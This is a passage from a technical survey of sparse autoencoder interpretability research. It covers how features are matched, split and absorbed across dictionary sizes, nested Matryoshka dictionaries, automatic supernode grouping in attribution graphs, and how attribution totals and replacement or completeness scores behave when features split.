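The simplest method compares decoder directions, the vectors that features add to the reconstruction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For each feature in the larger dictionary, Leask and colleagues find the most similar feature in the smaller one, and treat the two as related if their cosine similarity passes a threshold. Bricken and colleagues had compared when features fire. Comparing directions needs much less computation than comparing firing, and the two measures agree well for features that are at least moderately similar.

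Some features match almost exactly across dictionaries. In GPT-2 Small, the 768-feature and 1,536-feature dictionaries each have a feature for the word "with", and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Other features split in larger dictionaries. The smallest dictionary has a single weekday feature, while one with 49,152 features has separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The direction of the weekday feature is close to the average of the separate features' directions. Replacing the separate features with the weekday feature is much like Kadanoff's replacement of a block of atoms with one larger magnet.

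Compound features are harder to assign to a parent. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of equal length, a "blue square" feature midway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. At a threshold of 0.7 it has two parents, and at 0.72 it has none.

### Stitching

Leask, Bussmann and their colleagues developed stitching to test whether a feature from a larger SAE adds information to a smaller one, which cosine similarity doesn't establish. Stitching moves features from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Since a reconstruction is a sum over features, each new feature adds a term. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, but if it rises, the smaller SAE probably represented that information already and the combined SAE now counts it twice.

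Leask and colleagues used their eight GPT-2 Small SAEs, all for layer 8 and each twice as wide as the last. They first added the features of the 1,536-feature SAE to the 768-feature SAE one at a time. Features whose highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 almost always reduced the error, while more similar features tended to increase it. They call the first group novel features and the second reconstruction features. Of the 1,536 features, 657 were novel, and adding all of them cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 per cent. They report that, in general, about 35 per cent of the features in larger SAEs are novel and 65 per cent are reconstruction features.

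One novel feature fires on "make sure". The closest features in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error exceeds the larger one's by 0.77 on text where the feature is active, compared with 0.48 where it is inactive, as one would expect if the smaller dictionary could not represent the phrase.

Reconstruction features have to replace features in the small dictionary. The researchers linked every pair of features above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a unit, removing its members from the small dictionary and adding those from the large one. Swaps nearly always reduced the number of features active at once. Most swaps slightly increased the error when made alone, but when the researchers first added all the novel features and then made the swaps, both steps reduced the error on average. In this way they moved gradually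 from 768 features to 1,536, then to 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288.

The same procedure worked on two SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, but only after the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.4. They chose both thresholds by inspecting the data, so the boundary between novel and reconstruction features has to be set again for each model.

As a control, they compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size and found that 94 per cent of features had a match above 0.7. Most of the novel features in larger dictionaries therefore come from the change in size rather than chance differences between training runs. They also combined novel features from successive sizes into a single SAE and retrained its decoder. This SAE had about 40,000 features and a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304, though partly because many more of its features were active at once.

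Connected groups can also become too large to be informative. In the earlier example, the small dictionary has three colours and three shapes, and the large one has all nine combinations. At a threshold of 0.7, each combination links to one colour and one shape, which joins all fifteen features into one group. The only available swap replaces the whole small dictionary with the whole large one, which is valid but gives no information about which features correspond.

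### Breaking features into parts

Meta-SAEs allow a feature to have several parents. A meta-SAE is a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first instead of on the network's activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 meta-features on the 49,152-feature GPT-2 dictionary, with about four meta-features active for each direction. A rugby feature broke down into meta-features for sports activities, words starting with R, and references to Ireland, among others. The meta-features for the Android operating system included mobile phones and operating systems, but also Californian cities.

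To check that such lists were meaningful, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the original feature from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, where guessing would give 20 per cent. The meta-features also resembled features from ordinary SAEs of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-feature's direction with its closest counterpart in such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations of directions that smaller ones already have.

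However, a meta-SAE is far from complete as a coarse-graining map. It explained 55 per cent of the variance in the large dictionary's directions. Researchers also chose the number of meta-features, 2,304, so the decomposition has a dictionary size of its own.

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). They conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units at any single size, because novel features are evidence that a dictionary is incomplete and compound features are evidence that it is not atomic.

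### Differences between training runs

Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an overlap as low as 30 per cent between standard SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. The 94 per cent found in GPT-2 comes from a lenient measure that lets several features share the same match. Song and colleagues use a stricter measure, which pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one so that the total cosine similarity (ignoring sign) is as high as possible, then takes the average. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their features.

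TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest feature values on each input, scored about 0.80 on language-model activations. The researchers also generated synthetic data from 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, with at most three active at a time. A TopK SAE recovered these directions with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. They argue theoretically that the dictionary is determined up to order and scale if no two sufficiently sparse codes give the same activation and the SAE perfectly reconstructs rich enough data.

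This result is encouraging for TopK SAEs, but the synthetic experiment used the true dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. One-to-one pairing is also poorly suited to comparing dictionaries of different sizes. It would match the single base64 feature to one of the three features that replace it in the larger dictionary, and leave the other two unmatched or paired with unrelated features.

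### Feature absorption

Feature absorption makes matching harder because it can change when a feature fires while leaving its direction intact. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the word "short" as an example. A readable dictionary would have one feature for words that start with S and another for "short", and both would fire on "short". But because "short" always starts with S, its feature's direction can include some of the "starts with S" direction, and the general feature then doesn't need to fire on that word. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active feature, so the sparsity penalty favours this arrangement.

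They reproduced this in a toy model with four properties, represented by perpendicular directions. One property was present in 25 per cent of inputs and each of the others in 5 per cent. When the properties were independent, a four-feature SAE recovered all of them. They then made one of the rarer properties occur only with the common one. The SAE learned a feature for the common property that fired only when the rarer one was absent, and a feature for the rarer property whose direction was the sum of the two properties' directions. For this pair, the average number of active features per input fell from 0.30 to 0.25.

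In a 16,000-feature SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word fired instead. The "short" feature's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the general feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount of that direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from this feature, setting it to zero had little effect.

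To measure how often absorption happens, they trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read the full activations) to recognise first letters. They looked for tokens that a probe classified correctly even though every SAE feature for that letter was inactive. Such a token counted as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and that feature's direction had a small positive similarity with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

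They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, and showed no obvious pattern across layers. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the general feature fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point attention has moved the first-letter information to another token.

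Ordinary splitting is much easier to handle. Another SAE had separate features for lowercase and uppercase L, and a researcher who wants a single "starts with L" feature can combine them. By contrast, combining the obvious "starts with S" features would still leave out "short".

Small dictionaries also distort features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that when an SAE is too narrow to represent two correlated properties separately, the feature for one includes a small component of the other's direction. If one property implies the other and the SAE gains a second feature, absorption replaces this mixing. A comparison across sizes may therefore compare a small-dictionary feature that mixes two properties to a large-dictionary feature that fails to activate on some inputs that have its property.

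### Does the map compose?

A useful test from physics for any proposed map is whether going from a large dictionary to a medium one and then to a small one gives the same result as going from large to small directly. Decimation of the Ising chain meets this condition. Two rounds give tanh K″ = (tanh K′)² = (tanh K)⁴, and summing over three of every four spins at once gives the same formula. Starting at K = 1, both routes end at a coupling of 0.35.

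Scaling exponents depend on coarse-graining steps composing. Suppose a step that enlarges lengths by a factor b multiplies some quantity by Λ(b). If steps compose, then Λ(b₁b₂) = Λ(b₁)Λ(b₂), so Λ must be a power of b if it is smooth. Without composition, the result depends on which intermediate dictionaries the researcher trained, and there is no general reason to expect a power law.

Matching by a cosine threshold can fail even in two dimensions. Let the first coordinate stand for "starts with S" and the second for "short", and suppose that the dictionaries contain these directions:

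| Dictionary | Direction | Cosine similarity with small | Cosine similarity with medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Medium | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 |
| Large | (1, 2) | 0.45 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the large feature matches the medium one and the medium one matches the small one, but the large feature does not match the small one. Matching through the medium dictionary therefore classifies the large feature as a descendant of "starts with S", while matching directly classifies it as novel. Such cases could arise whenever two dictionaries absorb different amounts of the same direction.

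Novel features are a more basic obstacle because they have no match in the smaller dictionary. If 35 per cent of features were novel at each of the seven doublings from 768 to 98,304, independently of one another, only about 5 per cent of the largest dictionary's features could be traced through every doubling back to the smallest. One could assign the rest to the small dictionary's error term, which contains the missing information. But because the SAEs learn separately, a feature with no match in the medium dictionary might still have one in the small dictionary. The two-step route would then discard a feature that the direct route keeps.

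Absorption causes problems even when the directions match perfectly. The large dictionary's "starts with S" feature does not fire on "short", but the corresponding feature in a small dictionary without a "short" feature may. Mapping activations between the dictionaries by matching directions would then give the wrong activation for this word. To correct this, the map would have to send part of the "short" feature's activation to "starts with S", but a similarity of 0.12 is well below both thresholds used for stitching.

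A map with graded weights would avoid the threshold by expressing each large-dictionary feature as a weighted combination of smaller-dictionary features, much as in a meta-SAE. The test would then compare the direct table of weights with the product of the two intermediate tables. Leask and colleagues worked through four successive pairs of GPT-2 dictionaries, which could be used for such a test, but they did not report a comparison with going directly from 12,288 features to 768.

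### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, avoid the search for a map by training all the sizes inside one SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* fixes a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ and requires the first mᵢ features to reconstruct the activation on their own. In the notation used earlier, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives the reconstruction at size mᵢ as

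x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_{mᵢ}d_{mᵢ},

and training penalises the error at every size. The sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch of data.

Coarse-graining now means dropping the later features. Going from 16,384 features to 4,096 and then to 512 leaves the same features as going straight to 512, so the map composes by construction. Any fixed ranking of features has this property. For example, one could rank the features of an ordinary SAE by importance and delete them from the bottom. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compares this kind of pruning with nested training. Nested training has the advantage that the SAE must learn features that still reconstruct well after truncation.

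This requirement also counteracts absorption. If "starts with S" is among the first 512 features and "short" comes later, the first 512 must represent the initial S of "short" without the later feature, so training encourages the general feature to fire. The requirement does not counteract absorption between two features that always appear in the same nested dictionaries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports less absorption on Gemma-2-2B and on a small model trained on children's stories, with slightly worse reconstruction. It also reports better results on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept. An earlier write-up, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, described the probing results as mixed.

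Noa Nabeshima developed the same idea independently. Nabeshima's *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also addresses fragmentation, in which an abstract feature such as "female names" splits into many specific ones and disappears from the larger dictionary. In a nested dictionary, the general feature remains at every larger size.

Nested training, however, supplies only part of what renormalization requires. Removing the later features moves their contribution into the error term, and nothing records that "Monday" belonged to "weekday". The remaining features keep the same directions and values at every dictionary size, so no step corresponds to replacing K with K′. A researcher would still have to work out the effective interactions among the remaining features. The smallest nested dictionaries are also narrow SAEs, so they may be subject to the mixing that *Feature Hedging* describes.

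The guarantee also holds only within one trained SAE. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested training does not ensure that the same features will appear in another run or at another sparsity level. Two Matryoshka SAEs could both pass the composition test and still have different features in their first 512.

### Grouping features into supernodes

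Researchers who trace how a model answers a single prompt already coarse-grain by hand. They start with an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are the features that contributed to the answer and whose links show how much one node contributed to another. It can contain thousands of features, so they combine those with similar roles into supernodes, such as one for "Texas". Annotating a graph this way can take one to two hours. Three methods from 2026 automate the grouping.

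*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by their responses to a few related prompts. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" joins the "Texas" supernode, and one that peaks just before "Austin" joins "Say (Austin)". *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works directly with a model's neurons and clusters those that respond to the same input tokens and push the output in the same direction. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives each feature a short description and uses a language model to sort the descriptions into groups.

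| Method | What it groups | Intervention | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birardi and Paulo | Transcoder features, Gemma-2-2B | Swap one entity's features for another's | Random and high-influence features; human groups for one prompt |
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Silence or double a cluster | Other clustering methods; human-written labels |
| Patel and colleagues | Transcoder features, Gemma-2-2B | Silence or double the supernode for an intermediate step | Human groups for 15 graphs; random groups |

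Birardi and Paulo have the strongest controls. In 44,596 interventions, they suppressed the supernodes for one entity, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. For US state capitals, it did so in 72.8 per cent of 2,450 pairs. Interventions on random features, matched for number and layer, succeeded in 0.7 per cent, and those on highly influential features in 4.2 per cent. The success rate was 77.8 per cent for book authors but only 18.9 per cent for painters. These figures use the best combination of supernodes and steering strength for each pair, so a single fixed setting would do worse. With Dallas as the target, the automatic groups changed the answer for 40 of 49 other states, compared with 38 when human-made groups supplied the target features.

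Arora and colleagues also found that their clusters affect the model's behaviour. Silencing a "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent. On a prompt that sometimes elicits dangerous medical advice, silencing a cluster of 13 neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 28 to 88 per cent. Their comparison with a human annotator used groups that people had already selected, so it tests the automatic descriptions, not the grouping.

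Patel and colleagues found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 two-step questions, and steering it changed the probability of the right answer as expected. They also tested whether a language model could pick out a supernode's member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 80.8 per cent of the time for automatic groups of roughly human size and 66.6 per cent of the time for human-made groups. That comparison favours their method, which used such descriptions to form its groups. The two kinds of group scored almost the same when the language model had to recognise text that activates the supernode. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture known structure.

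Supernodes might remove the dependence on dictionary size, since three base64 features could go into one group, but the results of Patel and colleagues provide little evidence for this. When their method grouped about 208 features per graph instead of 27, the average number of supernodes rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. The count had little room to rise, though, because the method forms its groups from the 50 most influential features and then discourages new groups. All the features also came from the same dictionary, so the comparison didn't test different dictionary sizes.

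Clustering still requires a choice of resolution, which is now set by the number of clusters. Arora and colleagues chose this number by hand, using 64 for the capitals and 20 for the medical prompt. On a standard measure of how well separated clusters are, which runs from −1 to 1, their method scored 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64, so the scores give no strong reason to prefer either number.

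Their clusters may also fail the composition test. The algorithm starts afresh for each number of clusters, so the 16 clusters are not necessarily unions of the 64. Their baseline, Ward's method, merges clusters step by step, so its clusters do compose. But 12 to 15 per cent of the neuron pairs within its clusters had opposite effects on the output, compared with 0.1 per cent or less for the chosen method. Ward's method also used a simpler measure of similarity, so nesting may not be the cause of the difference.

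None of the three studies compares supernodes built from dictionaries of different sizes. Patel and colleagues came closest by running their method on both the model's neurons and its transcoder features for the same 100 questions. A direct test would be to build supernodes from two transcoders of different widths and check whether the same entity swaps succeed with both.

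## Attribution totals when features split or merge

A larger dictionary has more features and links, but the total attribution can stay the same. For example, if a coarse feature contributed 6 units to some output, the features that replace it would together contribute 6. Whether this happens depends on how one measures a contribution, how one treats opposite signs, and whether the target has a threshold.

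### Attribution in a replacement model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build an attribution graph. Besides attention, each layer of a language model normally has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes one token at a time. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature takes its input from the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the neurons gives a replacement model.

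For any particular prompt, they then make the replacement exact. They freeze the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales its activations at their original values. At each layer and token they also add an error node, which supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. The input to any feature is now a linear function of the earlier features' activations, and the attribution from a source s to a target t is

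A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt and w(s→t) is the connecting weight, the amount by which the target's input changes per unit of that activation. A source with activation 2 and weight 3 has an attribution, or edge, of 6.

The target's input before any threshold is the sum of all its incoming edges:

input = features + token embeddings + error nodes + bias.

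This works because the target's input activation is the sum of the token's embedding (its initial list of numbers) and everything that earlier layers added to it. Each MLP's addition equals the transcoder's reconstruction plus the error, and with everything else frozen, the target applies fixed weights to the whole sum. Any constants go into the bias. *circuit-tracer*, a public software library for this method (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), includes constant vectors in both the encoder and the decoder, whereas the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues have none.

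Attributions can sum exactly and still leave out the interesting part of a computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the text. The attribution graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it does not show why the model attended to that word, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

### Signed and absolute mass

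"Total attribution mass" has no standard definition. It can mean signed mass, which is the sum of the attributions with their signs, or absolute mass, which is the sum of their absolute values. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines a feature's influence with its sign, but selects features by adding up the absolute values of their influences.

In this example, a logit, the score a model gives to a possible next token, is 10. For simplicity, the token embeddings contribute nothing to it directly. The table shows how each of four dictionaries breaks down that 10.

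| Dictionary | Feature edges | Signed feature mass | Absolute feature mass | Error | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | 0 | 0 | +9 | +1 | 10 |
| Small | +6 | 6 | 6 | +3 | +1 | 10 |
| Feature split in three | +5, +4, −3 | 6 | 12 | +3 | +1 | 10 |
| Split, plus a new feature | +5, +4, −3, +2 | 8 | 14 | +1 | +1 | 10 |

Splitting the coarse feature turns one edge into three and doubles the absolute mass, but the signed mass is still 6. If the pieces add up to the original edge, absolute mass cannot fall when a feature splits, and it stays the same only if no pieces have opposite signs. It also has no upper limit, since edges of +106 and −100 would also add up to 6. A rise in absolute mass may therefore mean only that the larger dictionary contains more cancellation.

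Some real splits involve no cancellation. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All three have positive edges to the same set of later nodes, so merging them preserves both kinds of mass. The researchers generally want the members of a supernode to affect later nodes with the same sign. If the signs differ, the order of operations matters. Adding +5, +4 and −3 and then taking the absolute value gives 6, while taking the absolute values first and then adding them gives 12.

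To compute the edge between two supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues sum the edges over the source features but take a weighted average over the target features. If a target splits into three copies that each receive 6, averaging their inputs gives 6, whereas adding them would give 18.

Splitting a feature can change a ranked list of attributions even when all the signs agree. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It took the 16 features with the largest attributions to each of the top ten logits, without forming supernodes. If a feature with an edge of +6 had split into three with +2 each, all three might have dropped off the list. Some of the features it found were narrow, including one that affected the answer only when the starting year was between 6 and 14.

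### Totals that cannot change

The total in the table is 10 even when the dictionary is empty, because the error term is whatever the features don't account for. A dictionary of random directions would give the same total, as would any dictionary trained on a network with random weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about the local replacement model, which matches the original exactly on a fixed prompt because the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders miss.

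The contributions of features, error and bias add up to the same logit at every dictionary size by construction, so confirming this tests the software but reveals nothing about the network. The total is guaranteed to match only for a fixed target, such as a logit. When the target is itself a feature, the total may change, because a feature in a larger dictionary has its own encoder direction and may receive a different total input from the feature it replaced.

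The features' share alone is not conserved. Larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better, which moves attribution from the error nodes to the features, as in the last row of the table. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer on the language model Qwen3-8B-Base. They held the number of active features constant and found that each doubling of dictionary size reduced the unexplained variance by about 11 per cent. But a smaller error vector does not necessarily have a smaller edge to every logit, because the edge also depends on the vector's direction.

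The constant A in the Ising chain similarly accounts for the removed spins, but one can calculate A and the new coupling from the old coupling and then use the shorter chain by itself. Error nodes must be recomputed for each prompt by running the original network, so the coarse description still depends on the fine one.

To check an edge from feature A to feature B, researchers suppress A in the original model and see whether B weakens. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this test is nearly certain to succeed if attention is frozen, because the experiment uses the same decoder and encoder weights as the graph. The effect on features further downstream is a better test. If the graph has A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A with attention frozen is nearly certain to weaken B, but it might not weaken C.

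A total can be informative if it covers only a matched group of features. We could compare the edge from a small dictionary's "weekday" feature to a logit with the summed edges from the larger dictionary's features for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The two agree if the specific features add the same amount as the general one along the direction that affects this logit, but training does not require this. Absorption could make the comparison fail by moving some of a general feature's attribution to a specific feature that the researcher may have left out of the group.

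Such a comparison would need several prompts, because different members of a group may be active on each. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also seemed to become less general as the CLT grew. Randomly chosen groups of the same size would show how much agreement to expect by chance. Suitable dictionaries are public. Hanna and colleagues list two sets of CLTs of different sizes for Gemma 2 2B, but they do not report this comparison.

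### Targets with thresholds

The edges add up to the target's input, not its output. Suppose the target feature outputs its input unchanged if it is above 5 and outputs zero otherwise, and its only input is the coarse edge of +6. Its output is 6, and removing the coarse feature reduces this by 6, which matches the edge's value.

After the split into +5, +4 and −3, the input and output are still 6. Removing the +5 feature leaves an input of 1, which is below the threshold, so the output falls by 6 instead of 5. Removing the +4 feature also lowers the output by 6, and removing the −3 feature raises it by 3. The separate reductions add up to 6 + 6 − 3 = 9, but removing all three features together still lowers the output by only 6.

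Splitting the target causes a different problem. If two new targets each receive half the input, which is 3, and keep the old threshold of 5, neither is active. To preserve the output, the thresholds would have to change along with the features, much as the coupling has to change when one removes spins from the Ising chain.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often thresholds make predictions fail. The study used five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair on consecutive layers of a small language model. In a TopK SAE, the threshold is the k-th highest score on each input, so it depends on all the other features. Setting one feature in the earlier layer to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When it did, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73 to 84 per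 cent of the squared change in activations.

Reducing a feature by only a tenth changed the selection less often, in 19 to 25 per cent of cases. The kind of threshold also matters. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, setting a feature to zero pushed some later feature across its threshold in 69 per cent of cases, but such features accounted for only 5 per cent of the change, because a ReLU output rises smoothly from zero instead of jumping. With TopK, but not ReLU, splitting a feature can also displace others. If three active features replace one, they take three of the k places, so two other features drop out.

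An ordinary attribution graph assumes that the same features stay active. Li's margin graph instead adds the predicted change to every feature's score and selects the top k again. On one pair, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations, relative to the size of the true change, from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li put the predicted activations back into the model, the ordinary graph better predicted the intervention's effect on subject–verb agreement. This result, from one task on one pair, suggests that predicting feature activations more accurately does not necessarily improve predictions of the network's behaviour.

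### Sharing the credit for a nonlinear output

Edges depend on the slope at the current input. Other attribution rules divide the output itself among the inputs, and some handle feature splitting better than others.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), raises all the inputs together from a baseline to their actual values and adds up each one's effect along the way. With a baseline of zero, input xᵢ receives

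xᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(t x) dt,

which is its value times the average slope along a straight line. Let f = ab, with both inputs equal to 1. The slope with respect to a is b, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so a receives 0.5 and so does b. Now write a as 0.7 + 0.3. Both pieces have the same slope as before, and they receive 0.35 and 0.15, which is still 0.5 in total.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, treats the inputs as players who join a game in random order. Each player receives the average amount by which the output rises when it joins. Suppose there are two players and the output is 1 if both have joined and 0 otherwise. Whoever joins last adds the whole 1, so each player receives 1/2. If one player splits into two and the output now requires all three, each receives 1/3. The two new players together receive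 2/3, more than the 1/2 the original player received, although the total is still 1.

Not every split has this effect. With f = ab, the two pieces of a, 0.7 and 0.3, are each useful without the other, and the Shapley value gives them 0.35 and 0.15, just as integrated gradients does. A threshold can make both pieces necessary. For example, g = 5 × ReLU(a + b − 1.8) also equals 1 when both inputs are 1, but without the 0.3 piece the inputs add up to only 1.7 and g is zero. The table gives the total credit to a under four rules.

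| Rule | ab, a whole | ab, a split | g, a whole | g, a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the current input × value | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss when removed alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Attribution graphs multiply slope by value, which also keeps the total the same when a feature splits. However, this method attributes a total of 10 to a and b when the output is 1, so the attributions sum to the output only if the bias of −9 is included.

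The difference between the Shapley value and integrated gradients goes back to work on cost sharing, such as dividing a telephone system's costs among different kinds of calls. Billera and Heath, in *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982), and Mirman and Tauman, in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices* (1982), independently looked for pricing rules that satisfy a short list of axioms. One axiom, consistency, requires that when the cost depends only on the combined quantity of several goods, each good has the same price per unit as the combined good would. Other axioms require, for example, that prices cover the cost exactly and add up when costs do. Only the Aumann–Shapley rule satisfies all the axioms, and integrated gradients uses the same formula.

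The axioms are enough to determine a's share of f = ab. When both inputs are 1, (a + b)² equals 4. It depends only on the inputs' total, which is 2, so by consistency each unit of input receives 2, and a's share is 2. Expanding the square gives a² + b² + 2ab. Input a receives all of a², which is 1, and none of b², so its share of 2ab must be 1 and its share of ab must be 0.5. By the same steps, the 0.7 piece receives 1.4 from (a + b)², of which 0.7 comes from a². The remaining 0.7 is its share of 2ab, so its share of ab is 0.35.

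The ordinary Shapley value doesn't satisfy consistency because it depends on the number of players, and splitting a feature adds a player. Aumann and Shapley's version comes from the theory of games with a continuum of infinitesimal players. In effect, every input is already divided as finely as possible, so dividing one again makes no difference. Treating all the pieces of a split feature as a single player fixes the ordinary value, but this requires knowing which features belong together.

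For dictionary features, integrated gradients gives a group a total that depends only on the sum of its members' contributions to the activation, provided that the path from the baseline includes the error term and stays the same. If three narrow features add up to exactly the same vector as the coarse one, their total matches its total, whatever thresholds lie downstream. This guarantee covers only the signed total. Writing a as 1.5 − 0.5, for example, gives shares of 0.75 and −0.25, so the signed total is still 0.5 but the absolute total is 1. The guarantee follows from the attribution rule rather than from the network, but measurement can show how closely the narrow features' vectors add up to the coarse one.

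### Replacement and completeness scores

Researchers often summarise an attribution graph with two scores that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. To compute either score, one takes the absolute value of each edge and divides it by the total for all edges entering the same node, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and one node's influence on another is the sum of the strengths of all paths from the first to the second.

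The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the logit that runs from the prompt's tokens through features, rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score is the average fraction of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the logit. Unlike the replacement score, it gives partial credit for nodes whose input comes partly from error nodes. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

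Splitting alone can raise these scores because they use absolute values. For example, if a logit receives +6 from a feature fed entirely by the prompt and +3 from an error node, the replacement score is 6/9, or 0.67, and the completeness score is 0.80. If three features with edges of +5, +4 and −3, also fed entirely by the prompt, replace the original feature, the scores rise to 12/15, or 0.80, and 0.89, although the error is unchanged. The scores count cancelling features in full, whereas an error node's edge is measured after any cancellation within the node. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but in this example that still raises the replacement score, to 0.75.

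In practice, the scores rise with dictionary size. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated graphs on 260 prompts for an 18-layer research model, with CLTs ranging from 300,000 to 10 million features, and found large but diminishing gains. Using a CLT instead of a separate transcoder for each layer helped more. On one prompt from a patent document, with 10 million features in both cases, this change raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61 and the completeness score from 0.78 to 0.80. Reconstruction also improved with size, so at least part of the rise in scores probably comes from better coverage. The scores alone can't show how much comes from coverage and how much from cancellation.

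Results at a single dictionary size confirm that the scores measure more than reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs with 32,768 features per layer on 100 prompts:

| Method for choosing active features | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
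| TopK over a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, which provides more paths for influence. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), a nested SAE had a slightly higher reconstruction error than an ordinary one (0.167 against 0.162) but scored higher on both measures. The scores also rose with the length of the conversation, so comparisons between studies with different prompts are unreliable. For instance, *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on two small models, but these scores don't show that its transcoders are better than those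 in the table.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that a graph built from all of a model's own neurons, with no dictionary, has a perfect replacement score of 1 because it leaves no error. Transcoders are useful because they can reach a given score with fewer active units, but this advantage varies between transcoders. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of public transcoders scored higher than the most active neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Attributions to neurons also have the advantage of not depending on a dictionary size, because the network fixes the number of neurons. However, a single neuron may have several unrelated meanings.

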